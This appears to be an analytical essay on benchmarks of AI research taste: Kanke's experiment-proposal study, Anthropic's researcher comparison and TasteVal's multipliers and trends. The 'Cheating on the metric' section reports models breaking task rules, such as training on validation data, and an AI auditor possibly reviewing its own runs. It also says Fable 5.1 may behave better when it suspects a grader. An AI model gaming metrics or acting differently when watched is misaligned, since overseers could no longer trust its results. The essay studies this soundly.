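The direct way to find out whether an unpopular idea is good is to try it. Kanke gave six leading models seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026, recent enough that there was little follow-up work to copy. Each model read each paper and its code, then proposed five small experiments that would show whether some direction deserved a larger study. For each paper, it did this once as a single agent and once as a team of copies that drafted, criticised and revised. The model set a threshold that each result had to pass and gave the probability that it would.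 It also ranked the five experiments by how much they deserved pursuing. One model's provider refused a request, which left 415 experiments.

Either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then wrote and ran the code for each experiment, with one graphics processor and at most 45 minutes. These executors were not told which model had proposed the experiment, how that model had ranked it or what result it had predicted. Because the same two executors ran the experiments for all six models, a model that codes badly could still do well by having good ideas, so the design separates taste from implementation better than most tests do. Kanke deleted the results that came with the code and reran the evaluation on a fresh machine. All but three of the experiments produced a number.

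After the experiments ran, three models judged whether each one was valid and faithful to its proposal, and rated its research value from 0 to 3. Two of the three had searched the literature for close earlier work before the experiments ran. Kanke counts 194 of the 415 experiments (47%) as sound, valuable and new. The table gives single-agent results first and team results second, except in the middle column, which adds the two together.

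| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of five | Beyond the paper and not obvious | Sound experiments that passed their own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.6 / 3.3 | 42 of 70 | 24% / 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.0 / 3.7 | 42 of 70 | 27% / 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 10 of 65 | 53% / 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.4 / 2.9 | 7 of 70 | 57% / 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7 / 2.0 | 13 of 70 | 33% / 25% |
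| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 12 of 70 | 39% / 38% |

The four larger models proposed good experiments at similar rates, well ahead of the two smaller ones. They differed more in the kind of experiment they proposed. Astra and Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the original paper in ways few researchers would think of. Opus and Fable more often proposed checking the paper's claims or taking an expected next step.

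Their experiments also passed more often, but a high pass rate can mean that the model set an easy threshold. In one case, Kanke had four sets of proposals that each tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All four results supported the idea. Three of the proposals required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

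Of the 126 proposed experiments that were not obvious and went beyond the paper, 73 (58%) were sound, valuable and new, compared with 121 of the other 289 (42%). Two strong models proposed most of the unusual experiments, so this does not show that unusual ideas are better, but it is evidence against assuming that an idea is weak because few researchers would have had it.

The models were much worse at choosing among their own proposals. A model's top-ranked experiment was also the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment it wrote first was the favourite about as often. The models tended to write obvious follow-ups first and then rank the five experiments in roughly the order they had written them. Their top-ranked experiments were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new. Kanke points out that the models knew every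 experiment would run, so they had little reason to rank carefully.

The forecasts were somewhat better. Kanke scores them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The models scored 0.192, while a forecast that used only the pass rate on the other papers scored 0.240. Fresh copies of the same models, which saw only the paper and the five short descriptions, scored about 0.198. That difference is well within chance, so reading the code and searching the literature did not measurably help the models predict their own results.

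There is no human baseline, so nobody knows whether a good doctoral student would have produced two or four worthwhile experiments out of five. All the labels come from models. The auditors saw the results before they rated an experiment's value, and two of the three were also among the models being tested. Each model attempted each paper only once in each format. An experiment that fits into 45 minutes on one processor is also very different from the decisions that use most of a company's computing power.

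### Suggesting the next step in real work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how much its models contribute to its research, compares Claude models with human researchers. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments at which the researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. Several Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

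Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. All 129 moments are human mistakes, so these results don't show that Mythos has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A club player would also often improve on a grandmaster's moves if given only the grandmaster's worst ones.

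Hindsight makes this worse, because the judge had access to what happened after the decision and the models did not. That information revealed what was wrong with the researcher's direction, but not any flaws in the model's suggestion, which nobody had tried. Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison. As a check on the judge, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Hindsight favoured the researcher in these cases, since the judge had evidence that the researcher's choice had worked out.

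The two sets together can be used to estimate how the model would do in ordinary work. If a quarter of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, the model would win 0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20%, or 31% of the time. It would reach 50% only if about two-thirds of the decisions were detours. This estimate is crude, because most real decisions fall between the two sets and Anthropic gives the 20% for its models in general, not for Mythos. Still, it suggests that in early 2026 the researchers were usually better at choosing the next step.

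The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful to a forecaster than either score alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is less certain, because a judge from the same family could also favour the way newer Claude models write.

### What these tests add on problem selection

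Much of this evidence concerns experimental taste. Anthropic's researchers decided what to investigate before the models suggested anything. Kanke let the models choose their own question, but each started from a paper that someone else had picked, and only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. The models also tended to propose the same experiments. For one paper on faster text generation, all eight sets of proposals from the four larger models began with the same check of an argument in the paper's appendix.

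The two matching tests let the model choose the problem, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that finding directions is not the main bottleneck for their agents, but this holds only for broad directions. In automated research, agents that could see one another's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods that human researchers worked on, but only about half of the combinations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shared a specific problem with 1% to 3.5% of the human papers, whereas 19% to 28% of the human papers shared one with another human paper. The agents therefore did not reliably find the problems that people chose, and whether the problems they chose instead were better or worse is unknown because nobody worked on them.

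Model rankings also differ between the tests. Larger or newer models did better in the tests by Kanke and Anthropic, where a proposal has to hold up in an experiment or improve on a known mistake. An old model with poor ratings came first in one matching test, and a small model with broad ideas beat GPT-4.1 in the other. The Kanke and Anthropic tests therefore give forecasters some evidence that experimental taste is improving, but the matching tests show no usable trend in problem selection.

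Kanke suggests a study that would come closer. An agent and human researchers would receive equal, fixed research budgets to divide among their own experiments, and could change their plans after the first results. TasteVal has human experts and a limit on computing time, but it sets the problem in advance.

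## What TasteVal found, and why its measures grow at different rates

Jaffe and Sherburn gave most of their 20 models six attempts at each of TasteVal's eight tasks, with 40 hours of computing time per attempt. The model proposes experiments to improve a score, and a separate coding agent carries them out. The table gives results for six of the models, with 95% confidence intervals. The compute multiplier compares the computing time the experts and the model need to reach the same score, and the performance multiplier compares their final scores. The expert baseline is 1 on both, and a naive solution scores 0 on the performance scale. The Opus and Fable models are Anthropic's and the others are OpenAI's.

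| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.55) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.48) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 (0.39 to 0.98) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.37) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70); 1.68 with all models on seven tasks | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37); 2.25 with all models on seven tasks | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |

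The experts matched o1's final score with about 7% of its computing time, or just under three hours. By the same measure, Opus 5.5 would match the experts' 40-hour result in about 17 hours. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 refused to work on one task, so their scores come from the other seven. Comparing every model on only those seven tasks barely changes the results.

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (1.60) are also estimated to be better than the experts, but their intervals extend down to about 0.75, so either could plausibly be slower than the experts on other tasks of this kind.

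The best models got ahead without proposing more experiments. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 per attempt, compared with about 49 for the experts, although one experiment can include several training runs, and Fable 5.1 often combined runs this way. The experts were better at judging whether a result could be due to chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

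### Eight tasks and wide intervals

Each model attempts each of the eight tasks six times, for a total of 48 runs. The intervals are still wide because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks. The model's overall score is the geometric mean of its task scores (the eighth root of their product), which depends heavily on which tasks are in the test.

To estimate this dependence, Jaffe and Sherburn draw eight tasks at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, then draw runs within each task and recalculate the score. They repeat this 1,000 times to get an interval. Suppose a model matched the experts on seven tasks and was 16 times as fast on the eighth. Its score would be 16^(1/8), or 1.41. About a third of the random draws would leave out the eighth task and give a score of 1, and a draw that included it three times would give 2.83.

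Halving the width of the interval on a logarithmic scale would take about four times as many tasks, each with its own expert attempts. Running this model a thousand more times on the same tasks would not narrow the interval.

The interval for Opus 5.5 therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about how it would do on other tasks of the same kind. Differences between its own runs contribute much less, so its average lead over the expert attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn collected is more certain for the tasks it attempted.

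It is less clear how well those attempts represent the experts, since there were only about three per task. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the expert baseline fixed when they resample, so the intervals don't account for how much better or worse the same people might have done on a second try.

Two models can have overlapping intervals even when one is clearly better, because their errors are highly correlated. A sample with more of the tasks on which the experts did poorly will raise every model's score. The ratio between two models' scores changes much less, and so does the slope of a line through all the scores. Jaffe and Sherburn are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's score.

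### The faster trend since December 2025

The trend covers 17 models that were among the leaders when they came out. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the logarithm of each compute multiplier against the model's release date, so that constant percentage growth would appear as a straight line. A single line fits poorly, because models from the middle of the period fall below it and those from both ends lie above it, as they would if growth had been slow and then fast.

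They then searched for the best date at which to split the series. For each release date with at least three models on either side, they fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. They measured the improvement with the statistic from a Chow test, a standard test for a change in a trend:

F = ((S₁ − S₂) / 2) / (S₂ / (n − 4))

Here n is the number of models, S₁ is the squared error left by one line, and S₂ is the squared error left by two. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have four adjustable numbers instead of two, and the divisors allow for this. A single line leaves 18% of the variation unexplained and the best pair leaves 4%. With 17 models, these rounded figures give an F of about 23, and Jaffe and Sherburn report 26.5.

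The highest F comes from a split at GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months (6.6 to 54) before the split and every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) after it. Individual scores show a similar change. From GPT-4 in June 2023 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the multiplier rose from 0.03 to 0.12, doubling twice in 29 months. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it doubled three times in a little over nine months.

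Anyone who tries many dates is likely to find one that looks like a break, so Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series with no break. Fewer than one in a thousand had a peak as high as the real series did. They also found a break at GPT-5.2 when they plotted the multiplier against the ECI instead of release date, so faster progress in general capability can't be the whole explanation.

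The date of the break is less certain than its existence. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of draws and at GPT-5.4 in 20%, with many of the rest at Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.7. The interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months already includes uncertainty about the date. With the date fixed, it narrows to 2.3 to 4.8 months.

The search also assumes that growth switched from one steady rate to another. If the trend instead bent upwards gradually, a single line would still fit badly, and the search would still find a break somewhere along the bend. This matters for extrapolation because the doubling time might stay at three months after a sudden change, but could still be getting shorter if the trend is bending gradually.

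Eleven of the 17 models belong to the faster period, counting GPT-5.2. They cover only nine months and about three doublings. They also all come from two companies, and successive models from one company probably share much of their data and methods, so they are not independent observations.

Within those limits, the estimate is fairly stable. Without the two newest models, the median doubling time across the resampled draws is 3.0 months, and 82% of the draws still show a break. Jaffe and Sherburn normally compare models far from the experts' level with another model and convert the result, but the median also stays between 2.5 and 3.0 months when they compare every model directly with the experts. The doubling time lengthens with less than 40 hours of computing time per attempt, but it stays within the original interval down to 10 hours. These checks all reuse the same eight tasks, so they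 could not reveal a problem that the tasks share.

Part of the growth may come from models thinking for longer. The trend uses nearly every reasoning model at its highest setting, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that more thinking raises the multiplier. In one variant, they kept Opus 5.0 from idling between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On six tasks, this raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38 (0.86 to 2.18) and its total cost by 53%. That increase equals about 1.4 months of growth on the trend, although the interval is also consistent with no improvement.

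There is strong evidence that progress on these eight tasks was much faster in 2026 than in the preceding years, but much weaker evidence about whether the new rate will last. Another year of models should help settle that, because a three-month doubling time would raise the score from Opus 5.5's 2.30 to about 37 by September 2027, while the earlier rate would raise it to about 4.

### Why the final scores grow more slowly

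The final scores from the same runs double only every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8). The evidence for a break in the trend is again strongest at GPT-5.2, but 12% of the artificial series without a break showed evidence at least as strong. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore fit a single line to the whole period. A smaller change in the trend could still be there without showing clearly in 17 scores.

The same runs can produce such different doubling times because a small rise in the final score can take a lot of computing time. Suppose the expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the computing time doubles and reaches 1 after 40 hours, so it was 0.9 after 20 hours and 0.8 after 10. A model that is 0.1 ahead throughout scores 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. It reaches the expert's final score in half the time, so its compute multiplier is 2, but its performance multiplier is only 1.1. The compute and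 performance multipliers are 4 and 1.2 for a model that is 0.2 ahead, and 8 and 1.3 for one that is 0.3 ahead.

More generally, if each doubling of computing time adds b to the score, and P is the performance multiplier, the compute multiplier is

C = 2^((P − 1)/b)

Each gain of b in the final score doubles the compute multiplier C, so a final score that rises by the same amount each month makes C grow exponentially.

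The 0.1 in the illustration is invented, but the published scores suggest a similar figure. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by 0.44 while the compute multiplier doubled about three times, or roughly 0.15 per doubling. With b = 0.15, the formula gives compute multipliers of 0.03 for GPT-4, 0.11 for GPT-5 and 1.9 for Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn measured 0.03, 0.12 and 2.30. But for o1 and Opus 4.5, the formula gives less than half the measured value. The formula can only be approximate, because the two measures average runs and tasks differently.

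This relation may also explain why only the compute multiplier has a clear break. The final score rose from 0.22 for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 0.53 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 0.012 a month. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, it rose about 0.047 a month, roughly four times as fast. In points, the final scores sped up almost as much as the compute multiplier did.

A doubling time, however, measures percentage growth. Going from 0.22 to 0.44 and going from 0.57 to 1.14 are both doublings, although the second adds more than twice as many points. If b is 0.15, the first doubling corresponds to a factor of 3 in computing time and the second to a factor of 14. Steady percentage growth in the final score would therefore make the compute multiplier grow faster and faster, even without a sudden change in December 2025. Seventeen models are too few to distinguish this pattern from a real break.

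The two doubling times are equally correct. The compute multiplier is the right measure for a company that wants to know how much computing power it would save with better judgement, or for a forecasting model that treats taste as extra computing power. The performance multiplier is right for a company with a fixed budget that wants to know how much its result would improve.

A single compute multiplier compares two researchers well only if their progress follows similar curves. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, explains in a note on measures of model ability that if one curve is the other stretched or squeezed along the cost axis, the ratio of costs is the same at every score. Otherwise, the ratio depends on the score chosen. The curves in the illustration have a constant ratio.

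TasteVal's leading models seem to meet the condition fairly well. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers as if every run had ended early, at various points from 10 hours onwards. Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4, and Fable 5.1's between 1.6 and 2.0.

The ratio is harder to interpret where the expert's progress levels off. If doubling computing time adds only 0.02 to the score, a model that is 0.1 ahead has a compute multiplier of 32, even though its final result is no better than in the earlier illustration. This may be one reason multipliers vary so much from task to task.

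Extra computing time may also not make up for a lack of taste. METR sees some reason to believe that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached, however much was spent on running them. TasteVal provides some support for this. Older models such as o1 often struggled to improve much on their first working solution and fell back on adjusting its settings, so doubling o1's hours would probably have helped it less than doubling its taste. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their score after 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

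Both multipliers leave out the researcher's cost, whether in salary or tokens. In an earlier post, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes it, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI systems, counting labour, tokens and computing time. METR illustrated it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where it estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending on four of their tasks. Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money, so they found no expenditure horizon within the range of budgets they observed.

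### Predicting the scores of experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn separately tested how well models predict the results of experiments, since a researcher who can predict results needs to run fewer experiments. Wen and colleagues had asked models which of two methods would do better, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the score itself.

The test uses 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of the tasks. People proposed some of the experiments and models proposed the others. The model being tested reads the task, a description of the new experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same attempt with their scores. It predicts the new experiment's validation score, which is the score researchers see while they work on the task.

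Jaffe and Sherburn divide each prediction error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the same attempt. If the scores had been changing by 0.04 on average and the prediction is off by 0.02, the scaled error is 0.5. They cap each scaled error at 2 so a few very inaccurate predictions can't dominate the average.

Repeating the last score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would make errors, because training the same model twice produces slightly different scores. To estimate this noise, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 of the experiments nine times each, which gave a noise floor of 0.211. They report that models have closed half the gap between these two figures, which implies an error of about 0.41.

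The achievable floor is probably higher than 0.211, because that estimate includes chance differences in training and scoring but not differences in how the coding agent might carry out the same description. Models may therefore be more than halfway to the limit. However, predicting the best score so far is a better simple rule than repeating the last score. It gives an error of 0.561, and models have closed only about 43% of the gap between that and the estimated floor. Jaffe and Sherburn give no human result for this test, so it is unknown whether models predict scores better than the experts do.

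The average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. This slow improvement is compatible with the compute multiplier's rapid growth. To save computing time, a researcher often needs to know only which of several experiments is most promising, and a model could become much better at picking that experiment while its numerical forecasts improved slowly. The error also can't fall below the noise floor, so it has no doubling time to compare with the other two.

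Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate the trend and estimate that models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. The date depends on their choice of an S-shaped curve that starts at the error from repeating the last score and levels off at the noise floor. The interval treats the four tasks as fixed, so it excludes variation between tasks, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in the compute multipliers.

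## What the TasteVal score leaves out

On the day TasteVal came out, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that it measures optimisation of a metric rather than taste. David Pfau, a machine-learning researcher, objected to its definition of taste.

In each task, Jaffe and Sherburn give the model a problem, some validation data and a program that scores any solution on that data. The model describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and sends back a report with the score. The model then decides what to try next. When the 40 hours of computing time run out, the result is the score of the model's chosen solution on hidden test data of the same kind.

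Hadfield-Menell's objection describes the task correctly, since the model's only job is to improve one number. But improving a number can require judgement when each experiment uses a lot of computing time. Opus 5.5 proposes about 24 experiments per attempt, far too few to try every promising combination of data, methods and settings. Blind search wastes computing time, so it gets a low compute multiplier. The model that came closest to blind search was o1, which tended to adjust the settings of its first working solution and scored only 0.07.

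Because TasteVal supplies the metric, though, the model doesn't have to do one of the harder parts of research, which is working out how to measure progress. A team that wants to make a chatbot more honest, for example, has to decide what counts as dishonesty, build a test for it, and work out whether a better score means more honesty or only vaguer answers. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn have already done this kind of work. They list the clean metric among the reasons their multipliers may overstate what models can do in real research.

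Because TasteVal defines taste as compute efficiency, anything that saves computing time also raises a model's score, including a recipe it remembers from a paper, which many researchers would call knowledge rather than taste. A company that gets its result in half the time benefits either way, but the saving may disappear on problems with no published recipe. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to limit this effect by writing new tasks and rejecting any on which a known solution to a similar problem would score highly.

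### Cheating on the metric

A model that optimises a metric may raise it in ways the rules forbid. Jaffe and Sherburn had an agent based on Opus 5.5 check every submission using all the transcripts and logs, then reviewed each violation it reported by hand. If a run's final submission broke the rules, they replaced it with the best valid one. The most common violation, found in a third of the invalid submissions, was training on the validation data.

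They found no violations in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest reasoning setting. For most of the other models, they found violations in 2% to 10% of runs. Cheating therefore probably doesn't explain the lead of the best models. But people reviewed only what the auditor, Opus 5.5, flagged, so they would not have caught any violations it missed, including those in its own runs.

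Fable 5.1's good behaviour may also depend on the setting. In about half of the 16 runs that Jaffe and Sherburn examined for this, it wrote about a "grader" or "verifier" that might judge its work, and it often chose the stricter reading when the rules were unclear. This doesn't inflate its score, but Fable 5.1 might be less careful in ordinary research, where it could also take shortcuts that improve a number without improving the model it is working on.

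### Hiding the metric

To find out how much the models rely on the metric, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the eight tasks. They removed the validation data, the validation scores and the scoring program, and rewrote the instructions to mention a hidden score without explaining how it is calculated. They left enough detail that success wouldn't depend on lucky guesses. Two models made six attempts at each task. The table gives their compute multipliers on these four tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

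| Model | With the metric | Without the metric | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64 to 1.85) | 0.54 (0.23 to 1.34) | 49% (19% to 104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.28) | 0.057 (0.021 to 0.16) | 40% (13% to 110%) |

The best estimate is that a model is about half as efficient without the metric. Neither drop is statistically significant, since both intervals for the share of efficiency kept extend just past 100%. But with only four tasks, even a real halving could easily fail to reach significance.

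The experts always had the metric, so the table can't show whether losing it hurts models more than people. If the experts would also have been half as efficient without it, Opus 5.0's multiplier against them would be 0.54 divided by 0.5, or about 1.1, the same as before. If they would have kept 80% of their efficiency, because they are used to building their own measures of progress, the multiplier would be about 0.7. Jaffe and Sherburn treat 0.54 as a lower bound for this reason. The strong form of the objection is that models do well only because someone gives them a number to improve. For that to be true, the experts would have to lose much less efficiency than the models do, and nobody has tested whether they would.

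In almost every run, both models built their own evaluation data. Opus 5.0 often assembled it from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for an unknown target is part of research judgement, and on this evidence Opus 5.0 was better at it.

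The experiment should change a forecast of the multiplier's level more than a forecast of its growth. If Opus 5.5 also lost half its efficiency, its multiplier would fall from 2.30 to 1.15, a delay of three months at the recent pace of one doubling every three months. Growth would slow only if newer models lost a larger share than older ones, and the estimates show no sign of this. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0, the multiplier rose by a factor of 8 with the metric and about 9.5 without it.

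Four tasks and two models are too few to rule out a difference, however. If Opus 4.5 kept all its efficiency and Opus 5.0 kept a quarter, the gain without the metric would be only a factor of 2. Each value lies within its interval, but they are less likely to both be true, because the models attempted the same tasks and probably share much of their error. Even with the metric hidden, the tasks are cleaner than much real research, because there is a single correct score to guess.

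### Why nobody invented anything

The tasks might also reward a kind of progress that eventually runs out. Jaffe and Sherburn cite Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's argument that AI research can sustain its own acceleration only if models propose new ideas and don't just make incremental improvements. To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes.

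A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings. A "composed" submission combines published components in a way nobody has published. A "modified" one changes the structure of at least one component, and an "invented" one has a structural component with no precedent in the literature. If the task is to select training text in nine languages, a submission that only adjusts the learning rate would be tuned, and one that joins a published quality filter to a published rule for balancing languages would be composed.

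Fable 5.0 classed none of the 540 submissions as invented, nor any of about 1,600 experiments from the top tenth of runs, including experiments that failed. But it didn't class any of the human submissions as invented either. It classed 20% of those as tuned, 72% as composed and 8% as modified, which is about two submissions from the 24 experts.

The tasks are probably part of the reason that none of the 24 human attempts produced a new method. A researcher with one processor and 40 hours can count on some gain from a sensible combination of known methods, while a new method may fail several times before it works, or never work. Combining known methods is therefore the best strategy, and a highly original researcher would look much like a competent one. The human sample is too small to show that experts never invent anything under these conditions. If experts invented something in one attempt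 out of ten, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no inventions in 24 attempts.

The standard for invention is also strict, and it was applied by a model, Fable 5.0, which had up to 100 steps to look for precedents to each submission. A persistent search will find a precedent for most things. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reused and altered existing components, so a strict judge might have called it "modified" rather than invented.

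The labels are more informative about how the models have changed. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from better runs were composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most 1 in 30 of any model's submissions were modified. The models have moved from adjusting recipes towards the mixture of methods that the experts used. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that progress so far has come from "shallow and moderate optimization", and that it may slow if further gains require new ideas. Their tasks can't show when that would happen, because even the strongest submissions didn't need new ideas.

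### What clean results hide about interpretation

TasteVal's clean scoring may also make a weakness in interpretation look harmless. Unlike the strongest experts, Fable 5.1 rarely checked how much scores varied by chance. Suppose a model tries 24 changes that all do nothing, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. The luckiest of the 24 will look about 0.02 better than average, and a researcher who hasn't measured the noise may adopt that useless change and build on it.

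Ignoring chance does less harm to a model's results in TasteVal than it would in much other research, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with little noise in the scoring. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1, an error of 0.02 hardly matters. If the noise were ten times as large, luck alone could make a change appear to cover a fifth of that distance.

The experts also worked differently from the models. They usually changed one thing per experiment, which makes it easier to tell what caused a gain. Fable 5.1 bundled its training runs and seldom abandoned an idea halfway. In the best human attempts, the experts cancelled about five experiments each, compared with 0.6 for Fable 5.1 and 1.6 for Opus 5.5. All the experts questioned an assistant that could read the coding agent's log, asking a median of 28 questions per attempt. About 30% of the model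 runs included no questions, and the median for the others was four.

The best models still reached the experts' scores sooner. On tasks with results this clean, careful interpretation may matter less than choosing good experiments. If so, the multiplier reflects experimental design more than interpretation. A test with noisier results could rank the experts and the models differently.

### Choosing problems, working at scale and waiting for results

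The largest omission is problem selection. Anthropic points out in its summary of TASTE that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time and resources. A model that ran each project 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts but chose projects only a third as valuable would produce less value for its employer than the experts would.

Models can be better at designing studies than at choosing questions. Hall and Myers (2026) tested models on political economy in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political economy is very different from AI research, where a good question may be easier to recognise. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat TasteVal as a measure of both abilities. Hall and Myers describe the trend in TasteVal scores as growth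 in AI's ability to "self-direct research", although Jaffe and Sherburn chose every problem in TasteVal.

The Brazilian business magazine Exame was more careful. *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) explained that the models did not have to train a successor or decide how to change themselves, and that a full cycle of self-improvement would require both.

TasteVal also can't measure how well a researcher predicts which improvements to a small model will carry over to a much larger one. Some don't, and a researcher with good taste can often tell which will. In the sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published, the researcher trains a language model with 33.5 million parameters. That model is the final product, so nobody trains a larger one to see which improvements last. At a leading AI company, a model that small would only be a way to learn about a much larger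 one.

The test also allows only one experiment at a time, so it doesn't measure how well an AI system can plan a batch of them. A company that launches 50 at once has to decide in advance which 50 will be most informative as a group.

Results also arrive quickly. Opus 5.5 ran 24 experiments in 40 hours, an average of less than two hours each, and scoring a solution typically takes under ten minutes. A team whose experiments take two weeks each gets about as many rounds of feedback in a year. It can't waste many of those rounds on uninformative experiments, and its members may disagree about what a result means long after it arrives.

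Jaffe and Sherburn tried to quantify these differences with a list of 16 features, compiled by METR, that make a task messy. Their tasks have 7.5 of the features on average, compared with about 3.7 for the tasks in METR's first time-horizon study. TasteVal is therefore less artificial than many tests of AI research ability. But they rated their own tasks, and they acknowledge that the missing features, such as unclear signs of progress and coordination with other agents, are among the most important in frontier research.

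The experts may have been at a disadvantage too. They had to describe every experiment to an unfamiliar coding agent, and an AI monitor rejected descriptions that were too vague or too detailed. It rejected between five and six experiments per attempt in the best human attempts, compared with about one for every two attempts by Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten, which suggests that they were still learning the system. Rejections used no computing time, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not see them as clear evidence that the experts underperformed. The experts also had to design and interpret their experiments without AI help, which many researchers now have at work.

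### Why models may be better than their scores

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including processor time at $2.50 an hour and the fees for every AI agent involved. An attempt by an expert cost $9,123, most of it salary at $119 an hour. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run Opus 5.5 32 times and keep the best result.

This advantage is less useful than it looks to a company short of computing power, because 32 attempts would take 1,280 processor hours instead of 40. Such a company would do better to spend the money on more thinking within the same 40 processor hours. The median model attempt took 48 of the 120 clock hours allowed, which leaves time for more thinking.

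More thinking seems to help. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 at three effort settings, and its compute multiplier was 0.58 at low, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. In the variant that made it keep thinking while experiments ran, it showed habits that a supervisor would encourage in a student. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment, and it searched the literature more widely.

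But the variant's gain over ordinary maximum effort could be due to chance, and the variant cost 42% more than Opus 5.5, which did about as well without the extra thinking. Nobody has spent close to $9,000 on a single attempt, so no one knows how far the gains would continue. The fees could also fall a lot. In early trials, a small change that let the model reuse text it had already processed cut the model's own fees to about a fifth without affecting its results.

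Jaffe and Sherburn also did little to tune the models' instructions and tools, and think that better ones, or a newer coding agent, could raise performance substantially. The experts used the same coding agent, so a better one would help them too, and would raise a model's multiplier only if it helped the model more.

The division of labour could hold a model back, because the model sees only reports and never the code. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore had Opus 4.8 do everything itself on all eight tasks. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed the coding agent. The ratio of the directing score to the solo score is 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so there is no sign that directing held the model back, but a moderate handicap is still possible. Working alone, Opus 4.8 did about three times as many training runs, scored its work half as often, and cost $101 per attempt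 instead of $190. It was also slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score.

The check covers only one model, and that model was also the coding agent. A newer model that codes better than Opus 4.8 might do better alone. A model from 2023 would almost certainly do worse, because it would have to write and debug its own code. So models' unaided performance has probably improved faster than the taste that TasteVal reports.

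### Which omissions affect the growth rate

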